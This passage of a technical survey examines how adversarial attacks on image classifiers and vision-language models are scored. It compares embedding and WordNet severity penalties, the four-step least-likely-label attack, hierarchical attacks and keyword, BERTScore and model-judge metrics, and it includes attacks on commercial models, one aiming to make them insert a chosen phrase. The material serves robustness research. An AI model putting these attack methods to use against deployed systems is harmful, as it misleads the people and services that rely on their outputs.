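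However, a source that matches well isn't necessarily a good measure of severity. The Dissimilarity Metric treats the network's weights as correct, so a source does well when it matches the network, including where the network is wrong.

### Two kinds of crane

ImageNet has two classes named "crane", one for the bird and one for the construction machine. A text model given only the name returns the same vector for both. Their cosine similarity is therefore 1 and the penalty is 0, so an attack that changes the prediction from the bird to the machine counts as no error. A program that used these vectors to choose near targets would select the machine as the closest label to the bird.

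*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, already described this weakness. It uses the two cranes to show that CLIP's text encoder can't distinguish between senses of a word when given only a class name. *Semantically-Prompted Language Models Improve Visual Descriptions* (2023) measured the effect on classification. Its baseline recognised 0% of the machines and 46% of the birds. With descriptions based on the separate WordNet entries, accuracy rose to 76% for the machines and 78% for the birds.

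Other researchers have renamed classes that share a name by hand, or dropped them. *NamedMask* (2022) changed the two "crane" labels to "crane bird" and "tower crane". It also separated "cardigan" the sweater from "cardigan" the dog breed. *ReCo* (2022) found two names that each occur twice in its list of ImageNet labels, and dropped all four classes. One was "crane", and the other may have been "maillot", which Kisel and colleagues report as the name of both a dancer's tights and a bathing suit.

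Shared words are much more common when synonyms and less familiar classes are included. *On zero-shot recognition of generic objects* (2019) found that 38% of ImageNet classes share at least one word with another class, apparently counting the full collection rather than just the usual 1,000 labels. One example is "cairn", which can mean a pile of stones or a breed of terrier. In the word vectors the paper used, "cairn" was close to monuments and far from dogs. A score based on that vector would heavily penalize mistaking a cairn terrier for another terrier. Ambiguous names can therefore make penalties too high as well as too low.

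WordNet has separate entries for the two meanings of "crane", the bird and the machine. The weights of a trained classifier also distinguish them, because the network learned each class from its own pictures and was not trained on the class names.

### Synonyms and wording

Labels with the same meaning should have a penalty near 0, but their names may have quite different vectors. "Notebook" can also mean a pad of paper, so its vector may reflect stationery as well as computers. Longer names help only if the added words clarify the intended meaning.

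The wording of other labels also affects accuracy. The table shows OpenCLIP's accuracy on three of the five classes that improved most when Kisel and colleagues replaced the original ImageNet names with the ones OpenAI wrote for CLIP.

| ImageNet name | Accuracy | New name | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| sorrel | 0% | common sorrel horse | 98% |
| bluetick | 0% | Bluetick Coonhound | 78% |
| rock beauty, Holocanthus tricolor | 22% | rock beauty fish | 96% |

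"Sorrel" is a colour of horse, but the word more often refers to a plant. These tests compared labels with pictures, but a distance between labels would use the same text vectors. If the vector for "sorrel" mostly reflects the plant, its distance to every other animal label is wrong.

Rewording one label can also change a classifier's accuracy on another. When Kisel and colleagues replaced "coffeemaker" with "coffeepot", recognition of "espresso machine", which kept its name, rose from 50% to 72%.

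*Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models* found similar effects in CLIP. Labels that leave out their broader category, such as "tusker", can score lower than labels that include it, such as "Asian elephant". CLIP also labelled pictures of screws "metal nail", which the paper attributes to some labels having a descriptive word before the noun and others having only the noun. Two published scores based on the same model may therefore differ only because the researchers worded the labels differently.

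Putting the name into a short sentence, or averaging the vectors from several sentences, reduces the problem. According to the CLIP paper, these steps together raised zero-shot accuracy by almost 5 points on average over 36 datasets.

The similarity of two synonyms, measured from a classifier's own weights, may partly depend on how long the network was trained. Filus and Żarski found that the weights for related classes first become similar during training and later move apart, probably because this reduces confusion between the classes. A network trained on ImageNet has to learn to separate even "laptop" from "notebook", since it loses accuracy when it predicts the wrong one.

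### Opposites in the same contexts

Text models give similar embeddings to words that appear in similar contexts, as opposites often do. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) notes that pairs such as "hot" and "cold" can have cosine similarities as high as those of synonyms, and that later studies find this in modern text models too. Members of one category, such as "cat" and "dog", can also have cosine similarities this high.

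*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) tested this on single words in three language models. In Pythia, an open model built for research, synonyms and opposites had slightly different cosine similarities at the first layer, but the difference disappeared in later layers. A small program trained to read the model's internal activity could still tell the two relations apart, so the model held information that cosine similarity doesn't show.

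Few ImageNet labels have opposites, so this problem matters more for other sets of labels. A classifier for traffic lights might have the labels "red light" and "green light", and one for medical scans might have "benign tumour" and "malignant tumour". Each pair shares a word and appears in the same kind of text, so a text model would probably place the two labels close together. The score would then give only a small penalty to the most dangerous errors these classifiers can make.

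*Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* (2016) improved the separation of antonyms from synonyms by training its word vectors with information about contrasting words. That may work for known opposites, but it would not help with two speed-limit signs, which call for different driving without being opposites.

### Agreement with people

Agreement with human judgements of similarity would be a reason to trust label embeddings despite these cases, but it depends heavily on the model. In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025), people voted on which descriptions were more alike. Cosines from OpenAI's Ada embeddings agreed with 83.6% of the votes, compared with 66.1% for SBERT, a version of BERT adapted for comparing sentences, and 64.8% for CLIP. CLIP agreed least with people here, though it was the best of the three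 language-based sources at choosing near targets for attacks. These results don't contradict each other, since people compared descriptions instead of class names, but success in one task doesn't guarantee success in the other.

Word frequency can also distort the result. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found that cosines from BERT underestimate the similarity of frequent words, compared with human judgements. If the same holds for labels, confusing two common labels would get a higher penalty than confusing two rare ones that people consider equally similar.

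Larger language models may do better, but a model that learns only from text has limits when the labels describe pictures. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) took concept vectors from LLaMA3-70B, which is much larger than BERT or TinyLlama. It found that the vectors differed from human judgements on features that people know mainly by sight.

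Researchers can also ask a model to judge similarity instead of comparing its vectors. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study by Du and colleagues that used 4.7 million judgements about 1,854 objects. People, a language model and a multimodal model each picked the odd one out from groups of objects, and the models' answers were strongly similar in structure to the people's. This supports using models as judges, but the study derived its vectors from those answers, so it doesn't show that the cosine between the embeddings of two label names is reliable.

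People and models may also differ in what makes two labels similar. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) gives examples in which most people matched "cat" with "meow" and "dryer" with "lint", while the models chose "rat" and "dishwasher". The people seem to have matched words by association and the models by type, although the paper warns that a handful of examples can't establish a general difference. For most classifiers, similarity by type is probably the better basis for a severity score. But none of these studies asked people how bad it would be to receive one label in place of the other.

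## Attacks that aim for distant labels

Untargeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers often change the label from one dog breed to another. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) considered untargeted attacks good enough for datasets with ten very different labels, but called it "uninteresting" when an ImageNet classifier mistakes one breed of sled dog for another. They wanted errors such as labelling a dog as an aeroplane, so they designed an attack that aims for the label the classifier rates least likely.

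A graded score measures the error at which an attack stopped, which may not be the worst one available. If an attack on a husky picture stops at "malamute", the penalty is low, even if an equally small change could have produced "aeroplane". Measuring the worst error requires an attack that searches for the highest penalty it can reach.

### The least likely label

The method of Kurakin and colleagues has four steps:

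1. Run the classifier on the unaltered picture and find the label with the lowest probability.
2. Change each colour value by 1, on the 0–255 scale, in the direction that raises this label's probability.
3. If a value is now further from the original than the limit allows, move it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, such as 20 for a limit of 16.

Later papers call this attack I-FGSM-LL or LL-BIM. It differs from untargeted BIM only in the direction of each step, since BIM lowers the probability of the correct label instead.

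Kurakin and colleagues tested the least-likely attack on Inception v3 with all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. It made the network mislabel most of them, even with a fairly small perturbation limit. But they compared attacks by top-1 and top-5 accuracy, which doesn't show whether the new labels were more distant. Shamsabadi and colleagues provide that evidence for ResNet-50, where the least-likely attack moved far more pictures out of their WordNet group than BIM did.

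The least likely label isn't always the right target, though. For the sheep farmer, the only mistake that matters for a husky is "wolf", which is probably among the most likely wrong labels. The attack also tries just one label, so it can fail on a picture even when an attack aimed at another distant label could succeed. And the least likely label depends on the classifier, so two classifiers may be tested with different targets for the same picture. A fixed table of distant targets, like the one that *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* built from label embeddings, avoids this last problem.

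### The easiest, the hardest and the costliest target

Carlini and Wagner report results for a random wrong label, the easiest one to target (their "best case") and the hardest (their "worst case"). They find the easiest and hardest by attacking every wrong label in turn. ImageNet has too many labels for this, so they try 100 random ones and take the easiest and hardest of those. Any particular label, such as "wolf", has only about a 10% chance of being in the sample.

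These cases rank targets by difficulty, while a graded score ranks them by penalty. But if an attacker can reach even the hardest label within the limit, they can reach every label, and so can always get the highest penalty in the cost table. Zhang and Wu's results suggest that this is nearly true of an ordinary ResNet-50 with a limit of about 16/255, so a worst-case graded score for such a network would be close to its maximum, whatever penalties the table assigns. The score can distinguish between classifiers only if they resist some attacks, or if the limit is small enough to put some labels out of reach.

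A user who fears one particular answer needs a different measure. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues define the risk for a single target label as the chance that an attacker can make the classifier give that label to a picture from another class, averaged over all the other classes. For the farmer's camera, this would be the chance that an attacker can set off the wolf alarm with a picture of something else.

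The general version replaces the average penalty with the highest penalty available for each picture:

worst-case penalty = (1/N) · Σ max C(y, f(x + δ)), where the maximum is over every allowed δ

With the exact-match table, this is 1 minus the robust accuracy. Any real attack gives only a lower bound, so a low graded score may mean that the classifier is robust, or only that the attack did not target severe errors.

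A direct way to search for the maximum is to sort the wrong labels by penalty and aim for each in turn, starting with the highest penalty. The search stops the first time the classifier outputs the target label. Labels that are true of the picture should have a penalty of 0, or the search may count a correct label as the worst error.

If the penalties are whole numbers, such as heights in a tree, a researcher can find the worst-case average penalty by running a separate attack for each height and adding up the success rates. For example, if an attacker can push 8 of 10 pictures to a label at height 1 or more, 5 to height 2 or more, and 3 to height 3, the worst-case average height is 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.6.

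### Leaving the coarse class

Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, use a single cut in the tree. They sort the labels into coarse classes and define a hierarchical adversarial example by four conditions:

- The classifier labels the unaltered picture correctly.
- The altered picture looks the same to a person, which in practice means that the change stays within a limit.
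- The classifier labels the altered picture incorrectly.
- The new label belongs to a different coarse class from the correct one.

On CIFAR-10, the coarse classes are animals and vehicles. Changing "ship" to "aeroplane" doesn't count, but changing "ship" to "frog" does.

Ma and colleagues first checked which errors an untargeted PGD attack causes. On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, 80.0% of the wrong labels stayed in the correct coarse class, compared with about 50% by chance. On CIFAR-100, which has 20 coarse classes of five labels each, the share was 36.8%, compared with about 5% by chance. The shares were similar for the networks' mistakes on unaltered pictures, at 84.5% and 33.7%. PGD caused far more errors, but they were about as severe as the networks' usual ones.

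Ma and colleagues' own attack runs targeted PGD towards each label outside the correct coarse class in turn. It succeeds as soon as the classifier gives the target label, and fails if it reaches none of them. They call this a "worst-case" attack, meaning worst for the classifier, but in Carlini and Wagner's terms it is a best case, because the attacker needs to reach only the easiest of the distant labels. Each CIFAR-100 picture has 95 such labels, so they ran the attack on 1,000 random test pictures rather than the full test set.

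The next table shows results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 with a limit of 8/255 and 200 steps per attack. TRADES is a training method that penalises a network when its output differs between the clean and altered versions of a picture.

| Training | Label correct, untargeted PGD | Coarse class correct, untargeted PGD | Coarse class correct, attack on distant labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.01% | 24.9% | 0% |
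| With untargeted adversarial examples | 20.9% | 37.0% | 24.0% |
| With examples aimed at other coarse classes | 16.8% | 40.8% | 21.0% |
| TRADES | 26.5% | 41.3% | 28.8% |

After the untargeted attack, the ordinary network still gives the correct coarse class for a quarter of the pictures. The attack on distant labels reduces this to 0%, so the network gets the coarse class right only because the untargeted attack does not need to change it.

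The order of the second and third rows depends on the attack. Training with examples aimed at other coarse classes looks almost 4 points better under untargeted PGD, but is 3 points worse when the attacker aims for distant labels. A 3-point gap on 1,000 pictures could partly be chance, though the order was the same for all four step counts at this limit. With the smaller limit of 4/255, the two networks scored almost the same.

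Matching the attack's loss to the score may not be enough either. Ma and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with a loss that also penalises any probability placed outside the correct coarse class, and compared it with a network trained without this penalty.

| Attack | Coarse class correct, usual loss | Coarse class correct, with coarse penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted PGD on the usual loss | 84.1% | 87.4% |
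| Untargeted PGD on the loss with the coarse penalty | 78.0% | 81.1% |
| Targeted PGD on each distant label | 77.4% | 22.3% |

The network trained with the coarse penalty looks better under both untargeted attacks, including the one that uses the same penalty, but it does far worse when the attacker tries each distant label as the target.

The untargeted attacks had also overestimated this network's ordinary robustness. A wrong coarse class always means a wrong label, so the network can label at most about 22% of the pictures correctly under attack, but the untargeted attacks had left 38% to 40% correct. Ma and colleagues don't explain the drop. The extra penalty may have made the network's gradients less useful to an untargeted attack without making the network more robust.

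Ma and colleagues also propose a defence that uses one network to choose the coarse class and a separate network to choose the label within each class. Combined with ordinary adversarial training, the defence raised coarse accuracy under their attack by 7.5 points on CIFAR-10 and by about 10 points on a 25-label subset of CIFAR-100. On the full CIFAR-100, the gain was 0.4 points, which is too small to show that the design helps there.

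Changing the coarse class isn't always a severe error. *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers* (2025) attacks an ImageNet classifier that first picks one of eight coarse classes and then a label within it. In one example, the attack changes the coarse class from "vehicle" to "clothes" by making the classifier rely on the person inside the car instead of the car. The two classes are far apart in meaning, but "clothes" may well be true of the picture.

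More recent classifiers show a similar gap between near and distant errors. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* tested three earlier versions of CLIP that researchers had trained to resist attacks on ordinary labels. When attacks targeted the parent category instead, such as "equine" for a horse or a zebra, the models had low robust accuracy. The altered pictures also often fooled the models on the ordinary labels. The parent categories are one level above the labels, so the test doesn't show how easily an attacker could make a model classify a dog as an aeroplane.

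### Near labels, far labels and parent categories

Jeanneret and colleagues compared three ways of using a whole tree of labels to guide an attack. Their tree is a biological one with eight levels and 1,010 species at the bottom. Two species are at distance 1 if they share a genus, 3 if they share an order but not a family, and 7 if they belong to different kingdoms.

Each attack runs PGD with a different loss, and each depends on a chosen height h:

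- The near-label attack considers only the correct label and the labels within distance h of it. It lowers the correct label's share of the probability within this set.
- The far-label attack does the same with the correct label and the labels at distance h or more. With h = 1, this includes every label, so the attack is ordinary PGD.
- The parent-category attack gives each category at height h the score of its highest-scoring species. It then lowers the probability of the correct category, so moving to another species in the same category doesn't help.

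Jeanneret and colleagues attacked only the pictures that the network had labelled correctly. Their published average distance also includes the pictures it had already mislabelled, which hides much of the difference between the attacks. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures, and the first of these two covers only the errors that the attack caused. The network is a ResNet-18 trained to resist attacks, and the perturbation limit is 4/255.

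| Attack | Robust accuracy | Average distance, new errors | Average distance, all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4% | – | 2.20 |
| Ordinary PGD | 12.3% | 3.2 | 2.81 |
| Near labels, h = 3 | 13.8% | 2.3 | 2.60 |
| Near labels, h = 5 | 12.2% | 2.9 | 2.76 |
| Far labels, h = 3 | 15.1% | 3.8 | 2.83 |
| Parent category, h = 1 | 15.1% | 4.1 | 2.87 |
| Parent category, h = 3 | 16.4% | 4.3 | 2.85 |
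| Parent category, h = 6 | 23.1% | 4.6 | 2.58 |

The near-label attack reduced accuracy the most, but by only 0.1 points more than PGD. It achieved this only at h = 5, where "near" includes every species in the same phylum. Jeanneret and colleagues suggest that unhelpful gradients from irrelevant labels slightly weaken PGD.

The parent-category attack caused the most severe errors but succeeded less often than PGD. With h = 6, it tries to change a picture's label to one in another kingdom, for example from an animal to a plant. It fooled the network on about a quarter of the pictures the network had labelled correctly, while PGD fooled it on about 60%.

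Which attack is strongest therefore depends on how the score combines the frequency and severity of errors. The near-label attack with h = 5 is strongest by robust accuracy. One of the parent-category attacks with a large h is strongest by the average over new errors, which ignores how rare those errors are. The parent-category attack with h = 1, which requires only a change of genus, is strongest by the average over all pictures. It adds 0.67 to the average distance, about a tenth more than PGD does.

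Part of this trade-off comes from giving every picture the same goal. The attack with h = 6 gains nothing from a picture that it can't move to another kingdom, even if it could have moved the picture to another family. An attacker could run all the attacks and keep the most severe result for each picture. This would fool the network at least as often as any single attack in the table, and the average distance over all pictures would be at least as high.

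The rest of the trade-off is harder to avoid, because distant labels usually need larger changes and the limit on their size rules some of them out. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) instead limits how threatening a change is, and it rates a change of a given size as less threatening when the two labels are further apart in WordNet. A fixed limit on threat should therefore allow larger changes towards distant labels. A classifier that confuses an English foxhound with a fire truck should then have a lower robust accuracy than one that confuses it with an Irish wolfhound. But a single robust accuracy combines the severity of the mistake with the size of the change, so a reader can't tell how much each contributed.

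### Pictures that are already wrong

When an attack is scored by exact match, the attacker can skip any picture the classifier already gets wrong, because it already counts as a full error. Under a graded score, the attacker may still be able to increase the penalty for that picture. For example, if the classifier calls a husky a malamute before the attack, changing the answer to "aeroplane" raises the penalty.

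This matters a lot for Jeanneret's network, which gets 68.6% of the unaltered pictures wrong. Jeanneret and colleagues also tested adding the parent-category attack with h = 3 to AutoAttack and attacking pictures that the network had assigned to the wrong species but the correct order. Robust accuracy was 16.7%, almost the same as for the parent-category attack alone, but the average distance over all pictures rose from 2.85 to about 3.60. Most of the increase probably came from making existing errors worse.

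### Training that follows the tree

Jeanneret and colleagues also used the tree to train a more robust network. They trained it on adversarial examples throughout, starting with the broadest categories and moving down the tree one level at a time. Each new category starts with the weights of its parent.

Across their tests, this raised robust accuracy by 1.85 percentage points and reduced the average distance over errors by 0.17. The gain in accuracy is the better evidence, since the distances come from the tree that guided the training. But in a comparison with identical training settings, accuracy rose more on unaltered pictures (from 29.6% to 34.1%) than under PGD (from 11.1% to 12.2%). The method may therefore have improved the classifier in general, with some of the improvement remaining under attack.

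Nobody seems to have repeated these measurements of severity on classifiers from 2025 or 2026.

### Keeping several labels consistent

Some classifiers can give a picture several labels, with a separate yes-or-no output for each. An attacker who removes the label "vehicle" may leave "car" in place, and a defender could detect the attack from this contradiction. Mahmood and Elhamifar (2024), in *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks*, designed an attack that avoids such contradictions.

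They arrange the labels in a tree, built from WordNet for two of their three datasets. If the classifier assigns a category to an image, it must also assign at least one label directly below it. To remove a label, the attack first finds the smallest set of other labels that must change with it. If a boat is the only vehicle in the picture, removing "boat" also means removing "craft" and "vehicle". The attack then changes all these labels together while trying to keep the classifier's other predictions the same.

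Mahmood and Elhamifar report two success rates. The first counts a picture if all the target labels changed, and the second also requires the final set of labels to be consistent. The table shows their results for a network called ML-GCN, with one target label and a limit of about 2.6/255. PASCAL VOC has 35 labels in this test and NUS-WIDE, another set of photographs, has 116.

| Attack | PASCAL VOC, target changed | PASCAL VOC, also consistent | NUS-WIDE, target changed | NUS-WIDE, also consistent |
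|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the target only | 100% | 75.5% | 99.7% | 43.5% |
| Change the target, hold all other labels fixed | 99.9% | 68.9% | 96.4% | 27.4% |
| Change the consistent set | 100% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 95.8% |

On NUS-WIDE, the first attack appears to lose more than half of its successes when success also requires consistency. The third attack shows that the network is nearly as easy to fool under this stricter rule, so the first attack's drop comes from its choice of goal.

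The consistency rule can also make an error more severe. An attacker who only has to remove "boat" can leave the correct label "vehicle" in place, but one who must also avoid contradictions may have to remove "vehicle" too.

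## Classifiers that answer in free text

A cost table needs a column for every label the classifier might predict, but many systems in use don't have a known list of labels. A commercial service may keep its list private, and a vision-language model, which takes a picture and a question and writes an answer, has no list at all. If one of these systems answers "dog" for a picture of a basenji, a breed of dog, the answer is correct but doesn't match the recorded label, so exact match would count it as an error even without an attack.

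A simple scoring rule, called text inclusion, counts an answer as correct if it contains the class name. This accepts "a basenji on a lawn", but it also accepts "this is not a basenji" and rejects "dog". *Fine-R1* (2026) reports that seven general-purpose multimodal models scored between 16% and 23% under this rule on one set of dog breeds. The scores don't show how many of the rejected answers named the wrong breed and how many just said "dog".

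### A person as the judge

Zhao, Dang and Larson (2022), in *The Importance of Image Interpretation*, had a person compare the answers with the recorded labels. They tested Google Cloud Vision's object detection and label detection services without knowing which labels either could return. Each service returns at most ten labels per picture.

Zhao and colleagues gave each of 400 pictures with ImageNet labels a random target label. They altered every picture with three targeted attacks, using four ImageNet networks and an L∞ limit of 16 on the 0–255 scale, and then submitted the altered pictures to Google. The CE attack uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss, Po+Trip uses a loss based on distances, and Logit uses a loss that only raises the target label's logit.

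The judge counted an untargeted attack as successful only if none of the top ten labels was related to the recorded label, and a targeted attack only if at least one was related to the target. "Related" meant that the label named a broader category, as "dog" does for a basenji.

| Service and goal | Unaltered | CE | Po+Trip | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, untargeted | 31.5% | 53.0% | 51.75% | 62.5% |
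| Object detection, targeted | 0% | 9.0% | 8.5% | 19.25% |
| Label detection, untargeted | 9.75% | 34.0% | 22.5% | 35.0% |
| Label detection, targeted | 0% | 4.5% | 2.25% | 6.25% |

The "unaltered" column shows why a study like this needs a baseline. Object detection returned no related label for 31.5% of the pictures before any attack and for 62.5% after the Logit attack. A reader who saw only the second figure would blame the attack for all of those failures.

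The baseline also affects the comparison between the services. Zhao and colleagues conclude that object detection is much easier to mislead than label detection. Under CE, its failure rate is 19 points higher. But among pictures that had a related label before the attack, CE removed every related label from at least 31% on object detection and at least 27% on label detection. For Logit, the minimums are 45% and 28%. The true shares could be higher, because an attack may also have added a related label to some pictures that had none.

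Part of the difference in baselines probably comes from the number of labels. Object detection returned an average of 2.58 labels per unaltered picture, and label detection returned 9.98. With more labels, there is a better chance that at least one is related, and an attack has to remove more of them to succeed.

The judge spent about 27 hours on 3,200 screenshots. The study had only one judge, so it can't show whether another person would have made the same decisions, or whether the same person would have made them again. The judge also handled all four versions of each picture in one session, and so probably knew which was unaltered.

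A consistently strict or lenient judge would distort the percentages more than the comparison between attacks. But on label detection, Logit beat CE by only four pictures out of 400, so changing a few judgements could reverse their order. Zhao and colleagues published the judgements and call for future studies to use more annotators and measure their agreement.

### Coffee or cup?

More judges would not settle every case. One picture has the recorded label "espresso". After the attack, label detection returned "tableware", "dishware" and "serviceware". The attack succeeded if the picture is meant to show the coffee, because none of these labels refers to coffee, but it failed if the picture is meant to show the cup. Judges could agree only if someone first told them what the picture was meant to show.

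A similar problem arises with a different espresso picture in the 2026 reannotation of ImageNet. The annotators replaced the label "espresso" with "coffee mug" and "goblet", so GPT-4o's answer, "espresso", is correct by the old label and wrong by the new ones.

The purpose of the attack matters too. Zhao and colleagues describe someone who wants to share photographs taken in a bedroom without a classifier recognizing that they show the inside of a house. Changing "bedroom" to "living room" would not help this person, even though neither label is a broader category of the other. The rule also sets no limit on how broad a related label may be. "Animal" and "organism" are broader categories of "basenji" too, so a classifier could avoid failure by giving answers too vague to be useful.

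### Mapping answers to class names

Researchers can also convert each free-text answer into a label from a fixed list and then use any of the usual scores. Kisel and colleagues tested this on unaltered pictures in their 625-class study. They turned each answer and all 1,000 ImageNet class names into text vectors and chose the class whose vector was closest to the answer's.

They used this mapping in two settings. In the first, the model was given all 1,000 names and had to choose one, but sometimes wrote something else. Earlier studies had counted such answers as wrong. In the second, the model was given no list and answered freely. The table shows accuracy on the new labels. The third column is calculated from the study's figures and leaves out pictures with no valid label, which the study always counts as correct.

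| Model | Answers not on the list | Of these, mapped to a correct label | Accuracy, off-list answers wrong | Accuracy, off-list answers mapped | Accuracy, no list shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 0.9% | 21% | 72.4% | 72.6% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o | 5.3% | 23% | 81.3% | 82.4% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 10.5% | 32% | 71.4% | 74.4% | 76.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 26.8% | 40% | 52.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% |

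Mapping LLaVA-OneVision's off-list answers to labels raises its score by 10 points, even though the answers themselves don't change. Removing the list of labels adds almost 8 more. Earlier work scored answers by text inclusion and found that models always did worse without a list. With the new mapping, two of these four models do better without one, so the earlier result was at least partly due to the scoring.

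The mapping still assigned a wrong label to most of the off-list answers, although some of those answers may have been wrong to begin with. The results also depend on the text encoder, the model that produces the vectors. Kisel and colleagues compared three encoders and used whichever gave each classifier the highest accuracy on free answers, so their results are somewhat optimistic.

The main danger in scoring attacks is that the mapping from free-text answers to class names always picks a class. ImageNet has no label "dog", so the answer "dog" has to be mapped to another name, perhaps that of a breed. If an attack changes the answer from "dog" to "puppy", the nearest class name may change as well. The attack would then count as a success in the fooling rate, even though both answers correctly describe the picture.

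### Scoring whole descriptions

Recent attacks on vision-language models often aim for a target picture instead of a target label. The attacker alters another picture so that the model describes it as if it were the target. Researchers score the attack by comparing the model's descriptions of the two pictures, or by checking its description of the altered picture against a list of words.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, introduced a keyword score that later papers have adopted. People write several keywords for each target picture, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and GPT-4o checks which of them match the model's description. For a threshold t:

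keyword matching rate = (1/N) · Σ 1[share of the keywords matched ≥ t]

The thresholds are 0.25, 0.5 and 1. With three keywords, these require at least one, at least two and all three to match, respectively. Li and colleagues checked 20% of the outputs by hand.

Two papers can use the same name for different keyword scores. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), GPT-4o takes nouns from the model's own description of the target picture. The score measures whether those nouns, or their WordNet synonyms, appear in the description of the altered picture. Because only nouns count, "eating" would not be a keyword. A poor description of the target picture would also produce poor keywords.

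Another approach compares the descriptions as vectors, without using keywords. *VIP* (2025) measures the cosine similarity between descriptions of the original and altered pictures. The attack is meant to hide one object and leave the rest of the description unchanged, so the attacker wants a high similarity, whereas someone trying to disrupt the whole description would want a low one.

*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares the descriptions word by word with BERTScore. This pairs every word in the attacked answer with the most similar word in the clean answer and averages the cosines, which gives the precision P. Doing the same in the other direction gives the recall R. The score combines the two:

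BERTScore = 2 · P · R / (P + R)

The same paper also uses ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that both answers contain in the same order. Suppose the clean answer is "a dog on a sofa". The wrong answer "a cat on a sofa" keeps four of its five words, so its ROUGE-L recall is 0.8. The correct answer "a puppy resting on a couch" keeps only three and gets 0.6. Under ROUGE-L, the paraphrase therefore counts as more damaging than the error. BERTScore should handle the paraphrase better, but it may also give "cat" and "dog" similar vectors.

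Like the fooling rate, both scores compare the attacked answer with the clean one, so they can count a corrected mistake as damage.

The third approach uses a language model as the judge. Li and colleagues (2025) asked one to rate the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1 and counted any score above 0.3 as a success. Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) published their judge's scale in *Beyond Random Starts*. A score between 0.5 and 0.7 means that the descriptions have the same subject but differ in perspective or detail, and a score between 0.3 and 0.5 means that they share only a general theme. Shahgir and colleagues require at least 0.5 for a success. If Li and colleagues' judge used a similar scale, their cut-off counted descriptions of different things as successes.

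Researchers still use these scores on current models. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) applies the keyword and judge scores to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, among others. GPT-6.1 Sol is both the judge and one of the models attacked. The judge reads only text, so an altered picture can't fool it directly, but it might give higher scores to descriptions written in its own style.

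### Where the scores disagree

Li and colleagues tested their attack on GPT-4o with 100 pictures. It succeeded 95% of the time according to the judge, but the description matched at least one keyword only 82% of the time, more than half of the keywords 54% of the time and all of them 13% of the time. A headline of "over 90% success" therefore depends on using the judge's score, the most lenient of the four. On Claude 3.5, though, the judge's score was slightly stricter than the one-keyword score, with success rates of 29% and 31% respectively.

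The choice of score can also change which attack looks best. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) compares two versions of its own attack, VISTA, with several older attacks. The table shows the strongest four on GPT-5. M-Attack is by Li and colleagues, and FOA-Attack is from *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025).

| Attack | At least one keyword | At least two | All three | Model judge |
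|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 87% | 63% | 24% | 96% |
| FOA-Attack | 91% | 42% | 30% | 92% |
| VISTA-Proxy | 88% | 35% | 19% | 93% |
| VISTA-Victim | 91% | 39% | 22% | 97% |

VISTA-Victim is the strongest attack by the judge's score, M-Attack when two keywords must match, and FOA-Attack when all three must. The paper emphasises the judge's score, which favours its own method. Each percentage comes from 100 pairs of pictures, so VISTA-Victim's lead over M-Attack is a single pair. M-Attack's 24-point lead at two keywords is much less likely to be due to chance.

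Judge scores and keyword scores differ because they measure different things. For the picture of a kid eating cake, a judge might give "a table of desserts at a party" a middling score, though it matches at most one keyword. "A kid riding a bicycle" also matches one keyword but describes a different scene.

The gap is even wider between a score that measures any change and one that measures whether the attacker got the intended result. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) tried to make four open models include a chosen phrase, such as a web address, in their answers. They compared 6,615 pairs of answers, each pair for the same picture before and after the attack.

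| What counts as a success | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The wording changed, by string comparison | 66.4% |
| The answer changed substantially or completely, by model judge | 46.6% |
| Any trace of the target appeared, by model judge | 0.756% |
| The target phrase appeared word for word, or nearly so | 0.030% |

The last row covers two pairs. The attack disrupted many answers but almost never produced the intended phrase, so the "success rate" could be anywhere from nearly zero to two-thirds, depending on what counts as success.

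String comparison is a poor measure even of disruption. BLIP-2, one of the four models, accounts for a third of the pairs and never changed its answer. The other three changed theirs in at least 99% of cases, so the overall rate of 66.4% mostly reflects BLIP-2's share of the pairs.

Scores for free-text answers also need a baseline from unaltered pictures, because many models generate their words partly at random and may describe the same picture differently each time. Researchers can measure this variation by asking about the unaltered picture twice and scoring the two answers as if one came from an attack. For attacks with a target picture, the baseline is the score between the descriptions of the unaltered picture and the target picture. The two descriptions may share a keyword by chance, for example if both pictures show a person. The main results of Li and colleagues and of *Where Can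 We Fool the Model's Mind?* don't include this baseline.

### Checking the model judge

Several papers have compared model judges with people. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, the judge agreed with human evaluation on 93.7% of 300 samples. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two judges agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree, was 0.81. The judge is therefore a reasonable substitute for people when attacks differ widely, but with about one disagreement in 16 samples, it can't show which of two attacks is better when they differ by one picture in 100.

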